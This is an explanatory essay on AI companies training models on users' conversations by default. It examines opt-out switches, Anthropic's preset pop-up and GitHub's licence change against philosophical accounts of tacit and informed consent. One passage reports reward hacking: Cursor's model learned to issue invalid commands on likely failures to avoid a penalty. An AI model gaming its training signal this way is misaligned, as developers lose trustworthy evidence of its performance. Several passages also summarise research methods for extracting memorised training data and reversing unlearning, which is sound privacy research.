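# Can Opt-Out Notices Justify Training AI Models on Users' Conversations?

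## How conversations with an assistant become training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train a model by showing it a vast number of examples and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The examples come from the public internet, business partners, paid trainers and, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, the people who use the product. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. A user who objects usually has to find a setting and switch it off.

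The material in question is interaction data: whatever a user types, uploads, accepts or rates while using an assistant, together with the assistant's replies.

### The path of one conversation

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to draft a letter to her landlord about mould in a bedroom. She pastes in the landlord's last email, mentions that her son has asthma, and complains that the first draft is too polite. The second draft suits her, and she closes the chat.

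AI companies collect more than the messages users type. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects prompts, uploaded files, the assistant's replies, a record of the steps the model took, device details and the user's general location. Coding assistants also record how programmers respond to suggestions. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep their code, says it collects the suggestions a programmer accepted or altered, the code around the cursor, and file names.

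Storage periods depend on the company and the user's settings. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a storage period of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who do not.

Before training, the company tries to remove the user's identity. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes cutting the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, and running tools that filter or obscure sensitive details. Cutting the link separates the tenant's account from her chat, but only the filter can remove her son's asthma and the landlord's name, which are in the text itself. OpenAI describes similar filtering, and neither company gives an error rate.

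People may read the chat as well. Google passes a subset of chats to trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. The reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google uses their suggestions to improve its models. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history.

Many conversations are filtered out before training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) started with about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and dropped about 6,000 because the user never wrote a second message. They wanted that message because it often contains feedback on the reply.

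One of their examples shows how a complaint turns into a change in the weights. A user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The assistant answers with a whole sentence, and the user objects that she had asked for YES or NO only. The method then runs the same model over the same reply twice, once without the objection and once with the objection in view, and compares the probability of each word:

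$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{chat so far, next user message})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{chat so far})}$$

Training makes a word more likely in future if its score $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here the words of the bare answer become more likely, and the filler around them becomes less likely. The tenant's remark about politeness would likewise make the stock courtesies in her first draft less likely.

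Finally the company tests the adjusted model and releases it, and from then on the tenant's complaint has a tiny influence on the model's replies to strangers. The cycle can be very short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, uses people's responses to train a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

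A company uses chats for more than training. It needs the text to answer the user, may scan it for fraud or abuse, and may save details to tailor later answers to that user. Training differs from these uses because the resulting model serves everyone and remains in use after the user has left. User settings partly reflect this distinction. When Google's activity setting is off, the company still keeps chats for 72 hours to respond and to protect its services, with some human review, but does not train its models on them.

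Even when a user has opted out, Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on chats that its safety systems flag. OpenAI warns in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, object that this lets a small gesture of approval override a deliberate choice.

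### Why developers want live conversations

Developers train on their own customers' conversations partly because, as King and colleagues note, they have already collected most of the English text on the open web. Conversations also have qualities that paid annotation lacks. Annotators usually compare answers to isolated questions that are not their own, whereas a tenant who asks for help writing to a real landlord knows at once when a draft will not do.

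*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often users give feedback, using a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user was trying again with a correction or clarification, and the share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise, so developers mostly gain a record of where the assistant fell short. The requests were clearly more varied than those in one standard set of annotated examples and slightly more varied than those in another. The data is noisy, and Jin and colleagues found that careful filtering was essential.

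Jackson and colleagues argue for training Cursor's model on real users' responses because engineers can simulate a programmer's computer convincingly, but the user is much harder to simulate. In a live comparison, edits by the model trained on real responses stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training signal also had loopholes. The team had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. The team fixed this by counting those cases as failures.

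Other experiments found gains of similar size. Kleine Buening and colleagues raised one small model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers, from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller model gained eight points on the same test but lost about one on a set of hard prompts. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages after it trained on interaction data from Microsoft's own employees, but it gives no figures. It seems safe to conclude that training on live conversations helps. None of these experiments measured how much a company would lose by using only the conversations of people who had agreed, but GitHub, at least, made its early gains with data from staff rather than the public.

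### What a user cannot take back

Opting out of training normally applies only going forward. Once a user opts out, OpenAI leaves new conversations out of training. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that chats a Claude user had previously allowed stay in training runs that have already started. Deletion goes a little further, since Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account.

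That last exception involves a trade-off. Cutting the link to the tenant's account protects her from whoever reads the chat, but it also removes the company's way of finding the chat again if she changes her mind. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that it has limited ability to locate one person's data in its training material generally, because it does not tie personal details to individuals.

Removing the letter from the finished model is harder still, because the model contains no file an engineer could delete, only weights that the letter slightly changed. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of what they were trained on, and compares them to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the textbook. This fairly describes how the weights work, but it leaves out memorisation. Models can sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text, and the experiments in *Extracting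 books from production language models* (2026) recovered two entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from one commercial model.

Books are a poor guide to chats, however, because a famous novel probably appears in training material many times and the tenant's letter once. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to her case. It examines post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and for which user conversations are especially suited. The researchers gave an open model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model produced questions and answers very close to real examples from its post-training set, mostly as near-paraphrases. A count of near-exact matches would have missed at least nine in ten of them. Examples that resembled other training text, or that recurred in several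 versions, were more likely to be reproduced. The technique requires control over the opening marker, which users of commercial assistants do not normally have.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that commercial chat models tend not to reproduce training text under standard extraction procedures. It also describes how researchers got around this by further training ChatGPT through its public developer interface, after which it produced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

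*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model tested on short passages of about ten words or word fragments completed passages it had never seen roughly 24% as often as passages from its training set. Some apparent memorisation is therefore just good guessing. The paper also describes book passages that a model had demonstrably memorised but would produce so rarely that no realistic number of attempts would extract them. The chance that a stranger will one day read the tenant's letter in a reply looks small, but if the model never reproduces the letter, that won't show it left no trace.

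The clean way for the company to remove the trace is to retrain the model from scratch without her data, which Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) call computationally infeasible in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, a set of methods that need less computation and alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Hu and colleagues tested five of these methods. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a social insurance number and a postcode, trained a model to memorise these details, and then applied each method to some of them.

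After one of the treatments meant to make the model forget postcodes, it answered direct questions about them with nonsense. Hu and colleagues then recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the letter or digit the model ranked *least* likely at every step. The treatment had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the ranking, so anyone who knew this could recover them.

The test required full access to the model, which an ordinary user lacks, and the model had memorised the details by design. It therefore helps measure how well removal works but gives little indication of how often models memorise chats in the first place. A newer paper, *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii and Plant, 2026), starts from the finding that training examples planted as a test can remain detectable after unlearning. Its method weakens the statistical link between the text to be forgotten and the internal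 states the model uses to predict it, and the paper shows that it scales to models with 70 billion weights.

Mireshghallah and Li think that memorisation gets too much attention. Stored transcripts are easier for a thief or a court to obtain. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times* lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. Users who permit training often permit longer storage too, such as Anthropic's five-year retention, and they bear that risk even if the model memorises nothing.

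### Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

Companies offer users this choice in different ways. Under an **opt-in** arrangement, the company uses the data only if the user actively agrees. For example, Google does not by default use audio and screen recordings from Gemini's live mode to improve its services. Under an **opt-out** arrangement, the company uses the data unless the user objects. GitHub adopted this arrangement for individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, from 24 April 2026. A **forced choice** is a screen that requires users to answer before they can use the service. In 2025, Anthropic told existing Claude users that after 8 October they would have to select a training setting to continue.

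A forced choice may be neutral or have one answer already selected. If the preselected answer allows training, a user who clicks through without reading gets the same result as a user who does nothing under opt-out. A company may also use more than one arrangement. OpenAI trains on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

Suppose the tenant's assistant works by opt-out. She closed the notice some months ago and has never opened the settings. Do the notice and her inaction give the company permission to train on her letter? She may have read the notice and had no objection, or she may have missed it, misunderstood it, or meant to deal with it later. The company can't tell which. The landlord, whose email is also in the chat, received no notice.

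If her inaction does not amount to permission, something else might still justify the use, such as the benefit to other users, the low risk once the company has filtered the text, or the fact that she could have objected. European data protection law recognises a ground of roughly this kind, called legitimate interest. A company that succeeded on such a ground could train on the letter but could not claim that the tenant had agreed.

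## What the notices say and how the choice is presented

The company can infer something from the tenant's silence only if she had a fair chance to learn how the company would interpret it. Whether she did depends on what the company told her and where it put the opt-out switch.

### The Stanford audit

The widest survey of such notices is an audit by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose chatbots by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American market. For each company, they collected the main privacy policy, the documents it linked to, and any others they found by opening a chatbot account and going through the sign-up screens and settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work. Most of their coding categories came from the California Consumer Privacy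 Act, which lets residents find out what data a company holds about them and have it deleted. A few came from European law.

The evidence for their main finding, that all six developers appear to train on chats by default, is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice inside Nova, Amazon's chatbot, telling users that Amazon may review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Other companies wrote only that they "may" train on chats, and the team treated "may" as "does" unless a company ruled it out. That reading seems sensible, since users cannot check whether a company exercises a right it has reserved. Still, the audit documents what companies allow themselves to do, and outsiders cannot see which chats went into which model.

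The team found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. The other three set fixed periods for keeping ordinary chats but seemed to keep some for longer, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence varies by company. The two exceptions are Anthropic, which bars under-18s but did not check ages, and Microsoft, which accepts teenagers but excludes their chats from training. Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule for teenagers, so the team inferred that they probably train on teenagers' chats by default. The audit is inconsistent about Amazon, which accepts users from 13 according to the text but not according to the comparison table. That leaves Meta and OpenAI as the clearest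 cases, though the evidence for both is only the absence of a stated exception. OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account linked to their own.

The audit contains other slips of this kind. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but the table lists one. A footnote describes Anthropic's 2025 change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, when it was the reverse. Apart from Anthropic's later announcement, the policies date from May 2025, so the audit is a better guide to the general pattern than to any one company's current terms.

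The team found that nearly every company described some practices on linked help pages but left them out of its main privacy policy. They had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's rules. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the linked pages. So even if the tenant were one of the few people who read the main privacy policy, she could still have missed the sentence about training.

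### The switches in late 2026

Many AI tools still collect interaction data by default, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), an October guide from the American digital rights group EFF. The main switches for personal accounts compare as follows.

| Assistant | Name of the switch | Preset position | What switching off covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improve the model for everyone | On | New conversations |
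| Claude | Help Improve our AI models | On (reported in 2025) | New chats, and older chats in future training runs |
| Gemini | Keep Activity | On for adults (March 2025) | Future chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Model training on text | On (2025) | Past, present and future data |
| GitHub Copilot | A setting under "Privacy" | On | Data from that point on |

The labels differ in how much they tell users. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The label mentions a benefit to other people but not the user's conversations, whose use for training the switch controls. King and colleagues think OpenAI chose the wording to make refusal feel selfish, and experiments on consent wording can test whether such phrasing works. Anthropic used to call its switch "Help Improve Claude", as an older copy of *How do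 I change my model improvement privacy settings?* shows. The newer copy calls it "Help Improve our AI models", which at least no longer suggests that the chats improve only the assistant the user is talking to.

Google's label doesn't mention training. In March 2025 Google called the setting "Gemini Apps Activity" and had it on by default for adults and off for under-18s. Now named "Keep Activity", it still controls both whether Google saves the user's history and whether Google trains on it. A user who switches it off to avoid training therefore also loses her saved history, the connection to Google Workspace (Gmail, documents and so on) and Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. OpenAI also tied history to training until it separated them in April 2024, according to Mireshghallah and Li.

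Microsoft has the plainest labels. Shawn Brink's tutorial for a Windows users' forum describes two switches, "Model training on text", which is on by default, and "Model training on voice", which is off by default. Microsoft's opt-out also reaches furthest back. In Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), the company promises that opting out excludes both past and future data. If the tenant switched off training today, OpenAI's terms would still allow training on a letter she wrote last month, whereas Anthropic and Microsoft would leave it out of future training runs.

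Meta's assistant is the hardest to refuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would notify European users, with a link to an opt-out form, before it began training on their content, including their conversations with Meta AI. Briceño (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Meta gave American users no way to refuse its AI features. Proton, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the comparison, adds that the right to object to Meta's use of the data depends on where the user lives. Many users outside Europe therefore do not seem to have even an opt-out.

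Microsoft and Google do ask users before training on their voice recordings. In Europe and Britain, Google cites consent as its legal basis for using audio and live recordings, and legitimate interest for using ordinary chats to improve its models. But the consent requirement doesn't cover the written transcript of a live conversation, which Google files under Keep Activity. If the tenant dictated her letter to Gemini with the usual settings, Google could train on the transcript without asking her, though it would need her consent to train on the recording.

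### What an opt-out leaves open

Turning off the training setting does not necessarily keep all of a user's conversations out of training. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the feedback buttons overrides the opt-out. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, may train on it. When a user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google also receives the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them.

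Other exceptions depend on what the user is doing, as with the chats that Anthropic's safety systems flag. OpenAI may use content from sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, to improve its models even if the member has switched training off. Google says its Gemini settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data, which it may use to improve its services.

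Some products and features also have separate switches, including ChatGPT's voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In Codex, a setting called "Include environments" controls whether OpenAI may train on the wider project a programmer is working in. Neither the main ChatGPT switch nor the "do not train on my content" request in OpenAI's privacy portal changes that setting. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to make the choice again in each browser. Conversations that a user moves to Gemini from another assistant fall under Google's terms, including those on training, regardless of what the user chose in the other assistant.

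Users can also protect a single conversation by using a temporary chat with OpenAI or Google, or an incognito chat with Anthropic, which the companies do not train on by default. These chats suit someone who knows before she starts typing that the subject is private. The tenant, who mentioned her son's asthma halfway through a letter about mould, probably would not have thought to use one.

*Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026), a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, tested how hard it is to stop 38 companies from selling or sharing personal data. Kraczon and Sherman followed each company's opt-out steps but did not submit the requests. At least 15 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not clearly link an opt-out form from their homepages, and at least 15 required several separate forms. These results apply only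 partly to training, because the training switches are in the account settings and take a few clicks. Anthropic also promises not to sell users' data, so a missing form for stopping sales matters less there. The study is better evidence of how the industry handles opt-outs in general than of how any one training switch works.

### Anthropic's pop-up

Until August 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on consumers' chats unless the user had explicitly opted in or had reported the material to the company. That month it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, under which users would choose whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users would see the choice in a pop-up, and new users would see it during signup. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that the company first set 28 September as the effective date and later moved it to 8 October, the deadline for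 existing users to choose.

The Verge described the pop-up in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. It had a large black "Accept" button for the new terms. Below the button, in smaller print, was a line about allowing the use of chats and coding sessions for training, with a toggle already set to "On". Tom's Guide reported the same preset for people creating new accounts in *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Anthropic tells users in its announcement that they have a choice, but does not mention in the text which answer is preselected.

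The toggle also controlled whether Anthropic would store a user's new chats for five years or 30 days. A person who pressed "Accept" to get back to work therefore accepted the terms and also, perhaps without noticing, chose whether Anthropic could train on their chats and how long it would keep them.

Anthropic describes this as opting in. In its policy log, the company says it uses chats "if you choose to allow us to". Its help page on training lists that choice first among the ways chats reach training, then adds "otherwise explicitly opting in", for example by joining a testers' programme. The word "otherwise" puts the toggle in the same category as volunteering to be a tester. Outside observers call it opt-out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared the old and new policies for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes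 to companies' terms, and recorded a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues also classify it as opt-out.

Anthropic's arrangement is best described as a forced choice with one answer preset. The company can point out that it put the question to everyone who kept using Claude, on a screen that mentioned training, and that it took no data from people who never came back. That is much better notice than a switch three menus deep. Critics focus on the user who presses the big button without reading the small print. Her chats go into training, whereas under an opt-in arrangement they would stay out. The button she clicked accepted the terms, and the company cannot distinguish her from a user who read the line about training and was happy with it.

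Anthropic applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats, but resuming an old chat brings all of it under those terms, because the material Anthropic may train on includes the entire related conversation. Suppose the tenant had started a long chat about her housing troubles in March 2025, when Anthropic still promised not to train without explicit agreement, and in November added one line asking for a phone number. The new terms would then cover everything she wrote in March. The announcement doesn't spell this out, and the limit to new or resumed chats sounds as if it protects everything written earlier. She could avoid the problem by asking in a new chat, but only if she knew she needed to.

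### GitHub's thirty days

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced the opt-out arrangement for Copilot that began on 24 April. It gave individual users 30 days to object but did not ask them to answer either way. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a post on a Japanese IT company's developer blog, notes that until then GitHub had clearly stated that it would not use data from any plan for training.

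The data GitHub lists includes prompts, suggestions, the code around the cursor, the comments and documentation a programmer writes, the structure of her project, and the way she moves through it. Private repositories can be opened only by their owners and invited colleagues. GitHub does not train on them "at rest", meaning on files that are simply stored there. But Copilot has to read parts of a private project to suggest code for it, and those parts count as interaction data. A programmer who uses Copilot on a private project every day could in principle pass much of it to GitHub in fragments.

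GitHub automatically excluded from training anyone who had previously switched off data collection for "product improvements". This was considerate, but users who had left that setting alone had permitted product improvement under terms that ruled out training. From April, GitHub treated the same inaction as permission for training as well.

Under the contract terms announced in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who do not opt out "grant GitHub and our affiliates a license" to collect their inputs and outputs and train on them. The affiliates include Microsoft, and GitHub promises that a user's opt-out will still apply to any data it shares. Opting out later stops further collection, but users must ask separately to have earlier data deleted. For people in the European Economic Area and Britain, GitHub gives legitimate interest as its legal ground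 under data protection law, which does not require their agreement.

Most of these companies describe users as choosing to take part in training, even though the arrangements don't require users to do anything. GitHub thanks those who "choose to help us improve our models". OpenAI explains the benefits that follow "when you allow your content to be used", and a few lines later mentions that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless the user opts out. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft describes a notice in its products, an opt-out control, and a wait of at least 15 days between telling users about the control and starting to train, then promises that "we will always ask first". A company that had users' agreement would not need to blur the difference between agreeing and not opting out. At the least, such wording is poor evidence of what users decided, because the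 companies wrote it before any user had seen the opt-out control.

### Personal and business accounts

Business customers get the opposite default at OpenAI and elsewhere. Anthropic left its commercial plans out of the 2025 change, and GitHub excluded Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reports that GitHub also excluded students and teachers who get the Pro plan free.

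The default differs between people who signed up for themselves and organisations that signed a contract. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default, but subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ also pay, and their switches start on too.

Companies have legitimate reasons for the difference. A business has trade secrets and duties to its clients, and an employee who forgets to change a setting shouldn't be able to compromise either. It also has someone whose job is to read the notice. Washington State University, for example, responded to GitHub's change with its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026). The policy restricts work on the university's code to Copilot licences that the university manages, and bars personal plans unless the user has switched off AI training and obtained written approval in advance.

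The tenant has no such office, although her chat also contains other people's confidences: her landlord's email and her son's illness. The reasons for protecting a business's data apply to some of hers, but she lacks a business's bargaining power and staff. OpenAI already asks organisations before training on their data, which makes it harder to argue that asking first is unworkable. However, a company that gets most of its training conversations from consumers would lose far more by asking them.

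## When silence can count as consent

A company that trains on people's chats without asking them may still have their permission if their silence counts as consent. Political philosophers have debated such claims since the seventeenth century because governments also rely on the consent of people who never explicitly gave it. Their work and later work on medical consent give some fairly exact tests for when silence counts as consent.

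### What consent does

People have rights over their bodies, their belongings and information about themselves, and others wrong them by ignoring those rights without permission. The philosopher Neil Manson illustrates this in *The ethics of biobanking* (2019) with a woman who owns a camera. Nobody else may use it without her permission, and she can limit that permission, for example by letting a friend borrow the camera but not use it in the rain. Manson thinks rights over personal information work in the same way, so a person can let someone use her data to process a payment without permitting any other use. On this view, the tenant lets the company use her letter to write a draft when she asks for one, but training a model on the letter needs further permission or some other justification.

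Consent is also something a person does. The political theorist Ben Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that nobody can presume it from a person's attitudes, because whether she has consented does not depend on how she feels about the matter. Even if the tenant would have said yes, it does not follow that she consented.

In *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), A. John Simmons allows one exception. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient because she would have agreed if she could. But when people can answer and nobody asks, Simmons thinks that claiming they would have agreed amounts to arguing that the arrangement is good or acceptable without their consent. A company can make that argument about training, but it should not present it as the users' agreement.

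Simmons lists five conditions for consent to be binding. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to give consent, be competent to give it and act voluntarily, and the thing she agrees to must be something consent can cover. Ignorance does not cancel consent if it results from the person's own negligence. This matters for the tenant, who could have read the notice but did not.

### Simmons's test for silence

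Simmons had already worked out when silence meets these demands. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he imagines a company chairman, Jones, who announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members give Jones a right to move the meeting, which he does not normally have, and take on a duty to attend. Simmons calls their consent tacit only because they expressed it by staying silent, and it binds them as fully as shouting "aye" would.

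The silence has this force because five conditions hold:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when it will be too late to object.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

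The first three conditions exclude silence that comes from misunderstanding the situation, the procedure or the time allowed. Simmons explains the other two by varying the Jones example. If tradition required objectors to do a perfect back handspring, a member might stay silent because she couldn't do one. If Jones were the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected, a member might stay silent out of fear. Nervousness about speaking up, or worry that Jones won't offer a lift to the station afterwards, does not invalidate the consent.

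Simmons argues that tacit consent is deliberate. He distinguishes signs of consent, which express a person's intention to agree, from behaviour that only suggests she would agree if asked. He thinks John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, confused the two when he claimed that travelling on a country's highways counts as consenting to its government, since most travellers don't intend to consent to it.

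Some online notices rely on Locke's reasoning. The University of Southampton's web archive tells visitors who continue without changing their settings that "we will assume that you are happy to receive cookies". GitHub's terms treat anyone who has not opted out as having granted a licence. Both organisations decide what a person's silence means, whether or not the person knows this.

Other philosophers require less for consent than Simmons does. An online note, *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, describes the legal philosopher Raz's view that an act or omission can be consent if the person believes it will change what someone else may or must do, even if that is not why she does it. One of his examples is a visitor who knows that everyone entering a park must follow its rules but goes in only to enjoy the park. On this account, a programmer who has read GitHub's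 announcement and keeps using Copilot probably consents, even though she is thinking only about her code. The tenant who missed the notice still does not, because she has no belief about training.

*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) goes further and defines tacit consent to a government as the absence of active dissent. That definition alone would cover the tenant. But it is more appealing for states, which can hardly ask every citizen about every law, than for an app, which can ask each user a question the next time she opens it.

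### Three kinds of notice

AI companies' arrangements fall roughly into three types. For each type, the table applies Simmons's conditions to a person who does nothing about the training setting.

| Condition | Switch buried in settings | Preset toggle at sign-up | Pop-up with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Fails, unless she goes looking | Depends on how prominent the line about training is | Depends on the same thing, though an interruption attracts more attention |
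| Period for objecting | Fails, because nobody invites an objection | Met, while the screen is open | Met, until the deadline |
| Known end | Fails | Met, if she realises that the button settles the question | Met, if the screen gives the date |
| Easy way to object | Met only once she finds the switch | Met | Met |
| No severe cost | Usually met | Met, if she can refuse and still open an account | Met, if she can refuse and keep the service |

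An opt-out switch buried in the settings meets Simmons's conditions least well, even though it takes only a few clicks to use. A user can object to the use of future chats at any time, but nothing prompts her to do so at any particular moment, and she cannot tell when it becomes too late to object for past chats. A public announcement is better. GitHub gave its users 30 days and a date, which satisfies the conditions about time, but only for those who saw the announcement. Gemini users lose saved history when they switch off Keep Activity, which is annoying but far less serious than the dire consequences Simmons has in mind.

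The toggle and the pop-up meet nearly every condition, but it is doubtful whether people are aware of the question they are answering. In the boardroom, Jones's question is the only business at that moment. On a sign-up screen, the person is trying to open an account, and the same button both opens the account and settles the question of training. If Jones had asked whether everyone was happy to break for lunch and move the next meeting to Tuesday, he could infer very little about their view of Tuesday from seeing them hurry out to lunch.

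Deadlines also differ in what happens to people who never respond. GitHub counted their silence as consent, whereas Anthropic required an answer. The only Claude users whose silence needs interpreting are therefore those who pressed the button and left the toggle alone.

A company might argue that some users' inattention doesn't matter as long as most users notice. A little arithmetic shows how much has to go right. Let $a$ be the share of users who notice the line about training, and $r$ the share of those who then switch training off. Everyone else leaves it on. Even if all the people who noticed the line and left it alone meant to agree, the share of the remaining users who really consented is

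$$\frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r)+(1-a)}$$

Suppose half of users see the opt-out notice and 40% of those refuse. Then only 37.5% of the people whose chats go into training have consented. If 90% see the notice, the figure rises to 84%. For any given level of attention, the more often people refuse once they see the notice, the smaller the share of the remaining users who have consented. So a low opt-out rate is little evidence of consent until the company also knows how many people saw the choice.

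According to Simmons, the conditions need not hold if the person later confirms that she meant her silence as consent. A company unsure whether users who left a toggle unchanged meant to consent could ask them again.

### How much a user has to understand

Noticing the line about training may not be enough for a user's silence to count as informed consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that a person gives informed consent when she authorises something intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Going along with a proposal is not the same as authorising it. A schoolchild who submits to a spanking from the principal has not authorised it, and a patient who obeys the doctor may not have authorised the treatment either. To authorise an act, a person must understand that she is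 taking on some responsibility for it and giving someone else the right to go ahead.

Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Either kind can occur without the other. They describe a 19-year-old who, after long discussion, gives a kidney to her badly injured twin in a state where people must be 21 to consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. More often, a hospital has a signature from someone who understood little, a formality that staff call "consenting the patient". Clicking "Accept" on a screen about new terms can easily be consent only in this institutional sense. It may form a contract even if the person who clicked doesn't know that the terms allow training.

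Their standard does not require long notices. They point out that a physician undergoing a procedure she knows well could give informed consent with no disclosure at all, and the same would be true of an engineer who trains language models. The standard also does not strictly rule out silence, since a person could authorise something by deliberately leaving a setting on. But probably few people who leave a setting unchanged think they are giving a company the right to do anything.

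Many philosophers think it is too demanding to require that people understand what they consent to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who receives a simple explanation that she could follow if she tried, but who doesn't bother. It is hard to blame her doctor for the result. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer develop an alternative in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), where consent can be valid if the person seeking it has treated the other party fairly, even if the other party did not understand everything. This gives AI companies their best defence of the preset toggle, since they can say that they put the choice on the screen and that users who skipped it are responsible for the result.

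The defence depends on how the company behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood the main risks ought to make some effort to explain again, even if the first explanation was perfectly good. A company can easily test whether people take in its notice. If it learns that most of them miss the line about training and doesn't change the screen, it is like a doctor who notices the misunderstanding and carries on anyway. If the designer put the question in small print under a large button, the designer has partly caused the misunderstanding.

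In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill reject the idea that better consent means more information. They criticise the habit of picturing information as something that flows from one person to another, because it hides the act of communicating. They see consent as a waiver. Certain duties, such as the duty not to deceive or to keep a confidence, already apply, and a person who consents sets some of them aside for a particular purpose. In their view, consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and more specific consent is not always ethically better.

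Merging OpenAI's scattered rules into one very long document would hardly help the tenant. On the waiver account, she needs to know which protection she is giving up, namely that the company will use her letter only to serve her. One sentence could tell her that. But Manson and O'Neill also hold that a waiver requires a distinctive kind of communication between the two sides, which hasn't happened if she never saw the sentence. So the buried switch fails their standard too, even though they ask for much less information than the usual consent form contains.

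The two accounts are less opposed than they look. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* combines them by treating autonomous authorisation as the act that waives a protection. The accounts disagree mostly about how much a person must understand for the waiver to be valid. A user who doesn't know there is a question about training understands too little on either account.

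### A fair chance to refuse

The debate over whether silence can count as consent is most developed in organ donation. Some countries let doctors take a person's organs after death only if that person opted in, while others allow it unless the person opted out. A third option, mandated choice, would require everyone to state a decision.

Saunders (2012) defends opt-out systems by arguing that, given suitable background conditions, people who do not register an objection actually consent by their silence. In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay (2015) replies that such policies neither secure actual consent nor respect people's autonomy, although he accepts that other considerations might outweigh this.

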